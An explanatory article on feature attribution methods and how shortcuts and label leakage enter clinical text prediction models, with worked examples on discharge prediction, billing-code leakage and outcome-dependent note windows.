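# Can feature attribution reveal shortcuts and leaked information in clinical text models?

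## The question and the terms it needs

Hospitals record much of their information about patients as free text, in operation reports, nursing entries and daily progress notes. Researchers train language models on this text to predict outcomes such as death, readmission or the day of discharge. A model can score well by relying on wording that reflects only how one hospital does its paperwork, or wording that reveals a decision the staff have already made. Such a model may fail in practice. Feature attribution, a family of methods that score each word by its contribution to a prediction, has become a common way to look for these faults, but it is an open question how much the scores can establish.

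In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of 1,956 elective spine operations at one academic medical centre. The model uses notes from the day of surgery to estimate the chance that the patient goes home the next day, which happened in 438 cases. One phrase they consider troublesome is "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". Whoever writes that has already predicted the discharge, and a model that relies on the phrase does well by copying that prediction. But the prediction may well be correct, and it may have been recorded before the model had to make its own. This makes it hard to classify the phrase as either an error or harmless.

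### What the model takes in and gives out

Before a language model can process a note, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word such as "home" usually stays whole, while a rare drug name is split into several pieces. The spine surgery model is a version of BioClinicalBERT. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer and colleagues, 2019) introduced that model, which is BERT, a general-purpose text encoder, trained further on clinical notes. An encoder turns a sequence of tokens into numbers, and a small final layer turns those numbers into a probability. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on examples with known answers until the probabilities fit a particular task. BioClinicalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and the software drops the rest, so a revealing phrase past that limit cannot affect the prediction.

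Larger generative models, which write text, can do the same job with more of the record. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) adapted an open model with 120 billion parameters. It takes in up to 16,000 tokens of a patient's notes along with a question in plain English, such as whether the patient will need dialysis during this admission, and returns a probability and its written reasoning. One model can thus answer questions about drugs, procedures, infections and death, where an encoder would normally need separate training for each.

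Both kinds learn from labels. A label is the recorded answer for one example, usually 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Prediction time is the moment at which the model would have to give its answer in real use. Turtel and colleagues picked a random moment *t* in each admission, gave the model only the notes up to *t*, and defined the label as 1 if the event occurred after *t* and before discharge. The quantity the model estimates is then

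P(event after *t* and before discharge | notes up to *t*).

A second language model assigned the labels from the later notes, so the dataset's ground truth depends on what the staff wrote and how that model classified it.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, advise developers to choose the prediction time *t* in advance and to judge what was available by when the record system stored each item, because other timestamps can be unreliable evidence of when the information was known. The spine surgery study sets its cutoff by calendar day. If a hospital needed a prediction at noon, a cutoff by day would wrongly let through a note from six that evening.

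### Ten patients and five measures

Suppose ten patients have surgery on Monday and four of them go home on Tuesday. The model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 to those four patients, and 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to the six who stayed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one patient who left and one who stayed, in which the patient who left has the higher probability. Two of the 24 pairs are ranked wrongly, because a patient who stayed has a probability of 0.6 while two who left have 0.4 and 0.3. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92. Random guessing would average 0.5.

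Precision and recall need a threshold. If the ward acts on every probability of 0.5 or more, it prepares three patients for discharge and two of them leave: precision is 2/3. Four patients left and the ward caught two, so recall is 1/2. (Medical papers often call these positive predictive value and sensitivity.)

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about one in five patients with a forecast of 0.2 should go home. Ten patients are too few for a proper check, but the average forecast (0.37) is close to the share who left (0.40). The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Here it is 0.137, and lower is better.

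Halving every probability keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.92. But no patient reaches 0.5 any more, so recall falls to zero, while the average forecast drops to 0.185 and the Brier score worsens to 0.214. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with an ovarian cancer model. Dividing its output by 100 would not change AUROC, but even women at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. The pattern also occurs in practice. In Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, several classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.9 and a recall of zero.

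The Brier score can mislead because its scale depends on how common the event is. Giving all ten patients a probability of 0.4 without looking at them scores 0.24. For an event that affects one patient in fifty, guessing the overall rate for everyone scores about 0.02, which looks excellent. Turtel and colleagues sensibly report such a baseline. On their test questions, a constant guess of 24.8% scored 0.1996, almost the same as the large model's 0.1994 before training, even though the model's AUROC of 0.70 showed that it ranked patients better than chance. Training lowered the Brier score to 0.145 and raised the AUROC to 0.80.

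None of these measures can reveal that a model relies on the phrase "home tomorrow". The test notes normally come from the same hospital as the training notes and share its writing habits, so the phrase is equally predictive in both.

### Shortcuts and leaks

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that does not reflect the task and may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut, which *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines as a decision rule learned from the training data that should not be expected to hold if the data changes slightly. For example, when a film review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", classifiers trained to judge the review's tone largely ignore the rest of the text. In medicine, *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko,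 Strobl and Stead, 2024) points out that a powerful model can learn the significance of a laboratory test being done at a weekend, or of an X-ray coming from a particular machine.

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Leakage is temporal when that information arises, or enters the record, after prediction time. Ramadan and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, suffers a cardiac arrest and dies. Only the pain is known on the first day, but the hospital finalises its diagnostic billing codes after the stay, so a model given those codes has information about everything that followed. Using only such codes, the team predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.97,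 and brain death was among the strongest predictors.

A model can have either fault without the other. Cardiac arrest causes deaths in every hospital, so the code's link with death is real, but the code can't be used for prediction on day one because it does not exist yet. The timing of the weekend blood test is known when the prediction is made, but its link with the outcome may depend on one hospital's rota and not hold at another. A check of timestamps will catch the code but not the blood test, which a trial at a second hospital may catch. That trial may miss the code if both hospitals bill in the same way.

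"Likely home tomorrow" does not fit well into either category. Cho and colleagues treat such phrases as a form of temporal leakage because they encode a later decision. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, would classify them differently. They reserve the word leakage for information that was not yet visible at prediction time, and put inputs that were available but carry a clinician's existing judgement, such as an unplanned test ordered by a worried doctor, in a separate class. To show how much this class can matter, they cite an early version of a widely used sepsis alarm from the software company Epic. Its AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than chance, when the evaluators excluded predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. A similar restriction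 barely lowered the AUROC of an updated version, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across sites. Yang and colleagues caution that, in both cases, excluding the later predictions also changes which patients remain, so the drop does not measure how much the clinicians' judgement contributed.

Lasko and colleagues think it is not necessarily wrong for a model to use such information. A radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and they see no reason to deny a model what a human expert would use. Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, likewise hold that the usual advice never to use data from the future is too blunt, and that whether a model should use such data depends on how and for whom it makes its predictions. This seems right, and it settles the surgical example better than any definition does. A model that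 collects the surgeons' own forecasts may be useful to a bed manager who wants tomorrow's numbers, but not to a surgeon who wants a second opinion. The neutral term for such wording is "proxy cue", which means words that stand in for the outcome, whether or not relying on them is a fault.

### What people hope attribution will show

Post-hoc attribution scores each token of a note by its contribution to a trained model's prediction, without changing the model. If "tomorrow" has the highest score in many notes, an auditor has reason to suspect that the model depends on it.

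How good a reason attribution scores give for a conclusion about a model depends on their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the model uses. Bastings and colleagues show one film review in which four common methods, applied to the same classifier, ranked the word "eastwood" anywhere from the top to the bottom. The strength of the reason also depends on what the auditor wants to conclude, and people often confuse four different claims.

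The most modest claim is confirmation. Somebody already suspects that the model relies on "tomorrow", looks up the word's score and finds it high. Discovery is harder, because the auditor has no word in mind and must notice, among hundreds of scored tokens, one that ought not to matter. Cho and colleagues flagged a token only if it scored high and was on a list of discharge terms drawn up beforehand. This is confirmation, although papers of this type readily describe it as "identifying" cues. A claim of absence, that the model uses no shortcut at all, is harder still to support. Scores on a sample of notes cover only those notes, and scores for single words may miss a dependence on the length of a note or the order of its parts. The last claim is prevention, that acting on the scores during training yields a model without the fault. Evidence for this has to come from the new model's behaviour,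 and a tidier set of scores is not enough.

Much of the hope goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced an attribution method called LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's highlights, which marked the patches that counted towards each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

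The result is striking, but it shows less than its reputation suggests. The researchers had planted the snow cue themselves, and nearly half the students had thought of it before seeing the highlights. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without highlights. The students also saw no highlights for a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether highlights would have lowered their trust in that one too. The experiment supports using attribution to confirm a suspected shortcut, and it suggests that people recognise a conspicuous cue when it is highlighted.

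The same paper has a better, less cited example of discovery. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and which nobody had planted. Its accuracy on web pages about religion was 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues also argued, without testing it, that explanations would expose leaked data in medicine, and mentioned a known dataset in which the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis. An ID number among the top features is also much easier to recognise as a leak than an ordinary word such as "tomorrow".

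Clinical teams have since reported similar finds. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* describes a study of children's respiratory disease in Indian hospital records. The researchers first replaced diagnostic words such as "wheeze" and "bronchitis" with a placeholder. SHAP, another attribution method, then gave great weight to the text field for the chest examination. The researchers read the field, found phrases like "wheeze present", judged that the field gave away the diagnosis, and removed it. They may have been right, but a doctor hears a wheeze before naming a disease, so the field could have held legitimate evidence as well as the answer. The team used the SHAP scores to decide where to look, but relied on their knowledge of how doctors fill in that field to judge what they had found.

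## How shortcuts and future information get into clinical records

Hospital staff keep records to treat patients, inform the next shift and bill for care. They write down what they expect to happen, add diagnoses after the fact, and order extra tests when a patient looks unwell. None of this is bad practice, but each habit can give a prediction model part of the outcome it is meant to predict. Whether a word highlighted by feature attribution points to a fault therefore depends on how it got into the record.

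### Plans and expectations in the notes

The most visible route is a clinician stating the outcome in advance. Cho and colleagues describe entries in the spine surgery notes from the day of the operation such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" and "likely home POD1" (POD1 is the first day after surgery), as well as the abbreviation "dc". Clinicians wrote these while the patient was still in hospital, so the timestamps are valid. The team filtered the notes by date before training, but "discharge" and "dc" were still among the words with the highest attribution scores. Clinicians also write "dc" for "discontinue", so a high score may come from a discharge plan or from an order to stop a drip, which makes it hard for an auditor to interpret.

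Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient's death just as staff disconnect the ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The patient is still alive, but everyone at the bedside expects the death. Features that strongly predict it are detecting an outcome that the staff already know about.

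### Billing codes that arrive after discharge

Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death during a hospital admission using only International Classification of Diseases (ICD) billing codes, with no laboratory values, vital signs or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital; 8,417 of the admissions (2.0%) ended in death. They split the data by admission date, used 70% for training and 20% for the final test, and excluded from the test anyone who appeared in the training data. AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest (the last two combine many decision trees). Published models that also used much of the rest of the record performed worse.

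The team then examined which codes the models relied on. In logistic regression, each code has an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of death change when the code is present and the other codes stay the same. The odds ratio was 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for an encounter for palliative care. For the two tree models, the team ranked codes by how much each improved the fit to the training data. Palliative care came first and do-not-resuscitate status second in the random forest, while do-not-resuscitate status came first and palliative care fourth in XGBoost.

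The team could find the leak with just a plain ranking of the features because each feature had a readable name with one meaning. In a free-text note, the same information might be spread across "family meeting", "comfort" and "extubate", each of which can appear in other notes without leaking anything.

The 17th-ranked feature in XGBoost was puzzling despite its readable name. It was superficial injury of the cornea, a scratch on the surface of the eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such a minor complaint mainly when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code indicates a low risk. This is a guess, because the ranking shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. Sedated patients in intensive care also get scratched eyes, since their lids may not close fully. If that explains the ranking, the code would indicate a high risk.

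Some ICD codes record conditions that staff knew about from the start, such as diabetes or a broken leg, and the study has no comparison model restricted to those codes. The 0.97 therefore shows how well finished codes rank patients by their risk of death, but not how much of that performance is due to leakage. Using finished codes to predict events in the same admission is a common mistake. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an event within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

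Keeping only codes with a "present on admission" flag would not solve the problem, because coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes, so it is also recorded in hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues suggest going by the time data were stored and replaying the patient's timeline in that order, as the model would receive it in use. They also want papers to state briefly where each class of variable comes from and when it becomes available.

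Albu and colleagues, whose guide covers structured data but not notes, warn that procedure codes have the same problem, since staff sometimes register them only at the end of the stay. They also advise researchers to extract both the time an item was true of the patient and the time it entered the system, where these differ. The first time is the right one for dating the outcome. If a nurse draws blood at 8 a.m. and the result arrives at 11, the result can date the onset of a kidney injury to 8, but a model making its prediction at 9 can't use the result because it hasn't arrived yet.

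### Treatments and tests that follow a suspicion

A prescription can reveal a diagnosis that nobody has recorded yet. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a model by Ye and colleagues that predicted new cases of high blood pressure in the following year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were blood pressure drugs such as lisinopril and amlodipine, so the model may largely have found people who were already being treated but had no recorded diagnosis. Checking timestamps would not catch this, because the prescriptions came before the label.

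Ye and colleagues had published this ranking themselves in an appendix, with the features plainly named, but their article discussed demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness. Outsiders were the ones who remarked on the evidence. Even a correct feature ranking helps only when someone with the right knowledge reads it and asks why a healthy person would be taking lisinopril.

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues showed how much one such input can matter by predicting which Covid-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without a variable for mechanical ventilation. Ventilation usually starts after a patient enters intensive care. Without the variable, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision from 0.49 to 0.17.

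The decision to order a test carries different information from the result. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count had, on average, better three-year survival than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual time. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient, so the timing of the test predicts survival better than the count does.

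The same team trained a neural network on what 973 US hospitals had charged for by the end of the first day of 42.9 million admissions. The charges show which tests and drugs the staff ordered, but include no test results, vital signs or notes. The network's AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.82 for a stay of a week or more, against 0.95 and 0.86 for a published model that had the full record. The team thinks such models may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". The comparison is loose because the published model came from only two hospitals, and patient demographics and provider details already supplied most of the signal. Still, the team warns that when a doctor suspects something serious, orders a test and rules the condition out after a normal result, the model may continue to predict a high risk because the test was ordered.

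### Labels built from the inputs

In other datasets, the label is derived from the inputs. Two public datasets for autism screening contain ten questionnaire answers per person, a total score and a label for autistic traits, and earlier studies reported accuracies above 95% on them. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, merged the two into 7,129 records and found that the label follows from the score. For toddlers, the label is exactly "score above 3", and for everyone older it is approximately "score of 6 or more". Deleting the score does not help, because a model can add up the ten answers. When the researchers also removed the answers, leaving only age, sex, family history of autism and history of jaundice, a strong standard model had an AUROC of 0.766.

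Although every date in these data may be correct and the answers are real medical information, a model that uses the answers to predict the label has only learned to do a sum that the questionnaire's instructions already specify. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found a related problem in many studies, which predict kidney disease from the laboratory values that help define it. Such a model can classify existing patients automatically, but its high score doesn't show that it can predict the disease early.

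Labels can also reflect local habits. If a definition of sepsis depends on a doctor ordering a blood culture or starting an antibiotic, the model partly learns when doctors on the ward do these things. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends repeating the analysis with a definition that leaves out antibiotics, to see whether the model still performs well.

### Templates, authors, length and gaps

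Suppose the surgeons at one hospital fill in a short template after a routine operation and dictate freely after a difficult one. The template's headings will then predict an early discharge. Similarly, if one surgeon takes most of the complex cases, that surgeon's name at the bottom of a note will predict a long stay. An attribution method may highlight the heading or the name, but an auditor may well dismiss it as noise because neither has any medical meaning. Lasko and colleagues describe a similar effect with patient numbers. If researchers collect mostly ill patients from one source and mostly healthy ones from another, and number them in that order, a low number predicts illness.

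The mix of note types in a patient's record can also be predictive. In *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020) predicted sepsis from notes in MIMIC-III and found that some note types were more common in one group of patients than in the other. A model could have relied on the note types instead of the notes' content. After consulting clinicians, the team kept only nursing and physician notes.

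Gaps in the record are harder still to see, because a method that scores the words of a note has nothing to score where an entry is missing. Staff measure what they are worried about, so a missing test often means that nobody thought it necessary. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Other gaps have more to do with routine. Albu and colleagues note that a ward may assess delirium consistently after surgery but only occasionally in other patients, and that staff make fewer manual entries at weekends, when fewer of them are working.

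### When the window depends on the outcome

Researchers can also create a leak when they decide which notes to keep. In the spine surgery study, they kept only notes from the day of surgery for patients who left the next day. For everyone else, they dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same operation on Monday, and staff write two notes a day about each of them. Anna goes home on Tuesday, so her file has two notes, both from Monday. Ben goes home on Friday, so his file has six, from Monday to Wednesday.

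Now suppose that all eight notes read "Comfortable, continue current plan." The wording no longer distinguishes the two patients, but the dates do, because a file with notes from only one date belongs to somebody who went home on Tuesday. On Monday evening, when the hospital wants its forecast, Ben's file also has two notes from one date. A model that had learned this pattern would predict that he leaves on Tuesday too. Cho and colleagues meant their rule to keep late planning language out of the data, but nobody can apply it without knowing the discharge date, which the model has to predict.

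The effect can be large. Imagine 100 such patients, of whom 22 leave on Tuesday (about the share in the study), 20 on Wednesday and 58 later. The Wednesday group also keeps only Monday's notes, because the day before their discharge is Tuesday. A model that checks only whether a file has any notes after Monday ranks each Tuesday patient correctly against the 58 and ties with the 20. If a tie counts as half,

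AUROC = (58 + 20/2) / 78 ≈ 0.87,

and the model has not used a single word. On Monday evening all 100 patients tie, and AUROC is 0.5.

It is uncertain how far this affected the published model. Cho and colleagues also describe their inputs as notes from the day of the operation, and if they used only those notes for patients with longer stays, the problem does not arise. Even under the rule as written, an operation report at the start of the file could fill BioClinicalBERT's 512-token limit and leave no room for later notes. The companion study by Cho and colleagues, on building deployable models, states the same rule, but most of its models used the frequencies of up to 10,000 words and word pairs, with no cut-off at 512 tokens, so they could more easily include text from later days. A phrase such as "POD 2" (postoperative day 2) would then come mostly from patients who had stayed, and a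 doctor would see it as ordinary clinical information.

Lasko and colleagues say this kind of leak is common. In sepsis research, the records of patients who develop sepsis often run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while other patients' records run to the end of the stay. Time since admission then predicts the label, and so does any event typical of the last days in hospital, such as weaning from a ventilator.

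Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, tested how well a model trained on case-control data works in practice. They chose childbirth because its course is well known. Using insurance claims from 2015, they trained models on one month of each woman's records, taken three months before she gave birth, or from a matched date if she did not. The models did well on test data built the same way, because the mothers' claims already showed that they were pregnant. The researchers then used the models to predict, from every woman's January records, who would give birth that year. Performance fell sharply, because women who gave birth late in the year had few informative claims in January. Models trained on January records performed somewhere between these two results. A recurrent neural network, the more complex model, did better than logistic regression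 on the original test but worse on the more realistic January test.

The fix is to end the window at a time that does not depend on the outcome, such as 6 p.m. on the day of surgery for every patient.

### What a timestamp filter leaves behind

The usual precautions with clinical notes are to drop discharge summaries and anything written after the outcome. Feng and colleagues considered dropping discharge summaries insufficient on its own, because a diagnosis can appear in any note once a clinician notices the symptoms. They took both precautions and then deleted every sentence that contained "sepsis" or "septic". Their task was also harder than most, because all their patients had systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), a combination of signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat that often precedes sepsis, and the model had to predict which of them would become septic. With 1,262 septic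 patients and 1,500 others, the model's AUROC was 0.75.

Information about the outcome can still leak through despite these steps. The team points out that a note describing a possible infection may be entered after the patient has received antibiotics, so its timestamp does not show when the suspicion arose. Very few notes existed from before the onset of SIRS, so to get enough text the researchers had to include notes from the following 24 hours, when staff might already be responding. A sentence such as "started vancomycin, cultures pending" contains neither of the deleted words, but it comes close to stating the label, which defined sepsis as a code for infection combined with one for organ failure or SIRS.

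Yang and colleagues list four problems with predictions from clinical records, and freezing the record at prediction time solves only one of them, the use of information that was not yet visible. Clinical judgement still shapes the inputs, even if researchers remove test orders, because a worried nurse also takes the patient's blood pressure more often. Judgement can shape the outcome too, as when surgeons grade a complication on a fixed date, days after they first became concerned. Treatment can also change the outcome, since a patient who receives antibiotics early may survive because of them.

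An audit that highlights words can help with some of these routes and not with others:

| Route | What an auditor might see highlighted | Does a date filter stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and outcome words | The phrase itself, such as "home tomorrow" | No, if staff wrote it in time |
| Billing codes | A code with a plain name | Yes, if it uses storage times |
| Treatments and tests | A drug or test, which looks like ordinary medicine | Only those from after prediction time |
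| Labels built from the inputs | Answers or laboratory values, which look like good predictors | No |
| Templates and authors | A heading or a name, easily dismissed as noise | No |
| Note length and missing entries | No particular word | No |
| Windows tied to the outcome | Usually no particular word, sometimes a day count | No, the filter may create the leak |

### Judgement and leakage in one sentence

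A clinical note might read, "Febrile overnight, cultures sent, started vancomycin." The fever is a fact about the patient, the cultures show that somebody suspected an infection, and starting the antibiotic was a decision to treat one. The entry is accurate and written on time, and a doctor taking over the ward would want to know everything in it.

In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis and colleagues distinguish appropriate from inappropriate leakage and ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. On a natural reading, cadence is when and how often the model runs. A score calculated once at admission cannot include cultures taken later, but one that runs every hour can. Perspective is whether the model looks ahead or back. A hospital counting last year's sepsis cases is looking back, so it should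 use antibiotic treatment as evidence. Applicability is which patients the prediction is for. The word "vancomycin" is fair evidence for ranking patients already under treatment, but it doesn't help an alarm for patients nobody is worried about yet, because they are not receiving the drug.

These questions are about how a model is used, and we can't answer them with attribution scores. "Vancomycin" could have the same high score in the alarm, where it is worthless, and in the ranking, where it helps. Similarly, Cho and colleagues concede that their own audit does not fully separate invalid cues from legitimate planning. In "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the first three words are the surgeon's forecast and the rest is a condition that somebody will check in the morning. Deleting the whole sentence would remove the forecast, but might also remove the note's only sign that the patient's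 pain was still a concern.

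## How attribution methods score the words of a note

To judge how much a word matters to a model's prediction, we need to compare the note with another version of it, such as one without the word. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they make this comparison, so two methods can rank the words of the same note differently.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding (768 numbers in the standard version of BERT). In the formulas below, x_i is the embedding of the i-th token in a note of n tokens, and f is the model's output for the whole note. This output can be the probability of the outcome or the logit, the number that the model's last step converts into a probability.

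### Gradients

The gradient of a token, g_i = ∂f/∂x_i, is a list that gives, for each number in the embedding, how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly. Software obtains the gradients of all tokens at once by running the model forward and then backward, as it does in training. The gradient norm reduces each list to its length:

score_i = ‖g_i‖ = √(g_i1² + g_i2² + …).

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and "tomorrow" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.03, 0.04). Its score is the norm of the gradient, √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Bastings and colleagues point out that some researchers average the gradient's numbers instead. This is risky, because a gradient of (0.03, −0.03) then scores 0 although the output responds to both embedding numbers. The norm reflects only small changes to the words that are there and involves no absent word. It is never negative,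 so it can't show whether a word raises or lowers the prediction.

Gradient times input does have a sign:

score_i = g_i · x_i = 0.03 × 2 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.02.

This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the output kept changing at its current rate. The method therefore represents an absent word as a vector of zeros, although it never runs the model on that vector. It requires the same computation, one forward and one backward run.

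Both scores fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, when a model is already certain of a discharge, the words that made it certain can get little or no score.

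### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, an input that represents missing information, to the actual note:

score_i = (x_i − b_i) · (average of g_i at m evenly spaced points between b and x).

In their example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check this sum and add more points if the sum is off. Each point requires a forward and a backward run of the model. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

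The baseline supplies the embedding that stands for an absent word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit for them. Other researchers use the embedding of a mask or padding token. With either choice, the points along the line between the baseline and the note are blends of the two that don't correspond to any real text.

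### LIME and Shapley values

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the note, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's output from the words that remain, by minimising

Σ π(z) [f(z) − (w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_n z_n)]².

Here z_i is 1 if word i is present in a copy and 0 if it has been deleted or replaced with a mask or "unknown" token, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies that resemble the original. The fitted w_i is the word's score. Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of words to have nonzero scores, to keep the result readable. In their version, deleting a word removes every occurrence of it, so three uses of "home" share one score. The model must run once per copy. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model made of 1,000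 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. The score of word i is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. The same number results from a simpler procedure. Add the words to an empty note one at a time in random order, record how much the output changes when word i arrives, and average this change over all possible orders.

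Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a set of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. They define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the words in S. This average is rarely available because a hospital has hardly any notes that match in all but one word. Lundberg and Lee suggest approximating it by filling in the missing features with values from other examples, as if features were independent of one another. For text, software often replaces the missing words with a mask token instead.

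The choice matters for an audit because the original definition can give a large score to a feature the model ignores, as shown by studies cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). If a model ignores "physio" but gives a higher output when a note contains "home tomorrow", and "physio" nearly always appears in notes with that phrase, then knowing that "physio" is present raises the expected output, and "physio" gets credit for the phrase's effect.

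Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the words. Twenty words have about a million subsets, and 512 tokens have about 10¹⁵⁴. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if π(z) takes a particular form, which gives most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, runs that regression on a sample of subsets.

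| Method | What an absent word is | Cost for one note |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | There is none | One forward and one backward run |
| Gradient times input | A zero vector, by extrapolation | One forward and one backward run |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline's embedding, such as zero or a mask token | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward runs |
| LIME | A deleted or replaced word | Often thousands of forward runs |
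| Shapley values (SHAP) | An average over other inputs, or a mask token | 2ⁿ forward runs for exact values, fewer with sampling |

### Seven ways to write the same thing

Clinicians often repeat themselves in notes. Suppose a note contains a low pain score and seven phrases that all indicate an upcoming discharge, such as "home tomorrow", "anticipate discharge in am" and "likely home POD1". The model gives an empty note a probability of 0.05. The pain score adds 0.15, and the phrases add 0.70 in total, whether the note contains one or all seven. The prediction for this note is therefore 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.70 = 0.90.

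The most direct test is leave-one-out, which deletes one item at a time and records how far the prediction falls. Deleting the pain score lowers the prediction by 0.15. Deleting "home tomorrow" leaves it at 0.90 because six other phrases remain, and deleting any one of those six instead has the same result. Each of these seven phrases therefore scores 0, although together they supply most of the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same weakness in a procedure that removed one feature at a time. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, probably because changing one feature often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

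Shapley values, which average each item's contribution over all the orders in which the items can be added, do better. In any order, the first discharge phrase added raises the output by 0.70 and the other six add nothing. Each phrase is the first of the seven in one-seventh of the orders, so it scores 0.70/7 = 0.10. The pain score adds 0.15 whenever it is added. The scores correctly sum to 0.15 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.85, the difference between 0.90 and 0.05. But the pain score ranks first, so an auditor who reads only the top line will conclude that the model relies mainly on pain. If the note had contained just one discharge phrase, that phrase would have scored 0.70.

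The other methods have the same problem. Suppose the model adds up its evidence from the phrases but caps the total at the amount one phrase supplies. With seven phrases, the total is far above the cap, so the gradient is zero for each of them. Integrated gradients from an empty baseline gives each phrase 0.10, the same as Shapley. LIME can give each phrase less than that. If it drops each item from a copy with a probability of one half and weights all copies equally, a given phrase affects the output only in the one copy in 64 that has lost the other six. The phrase then gets 0.70/64, or about 0.01, while the pain score gets 0.15.

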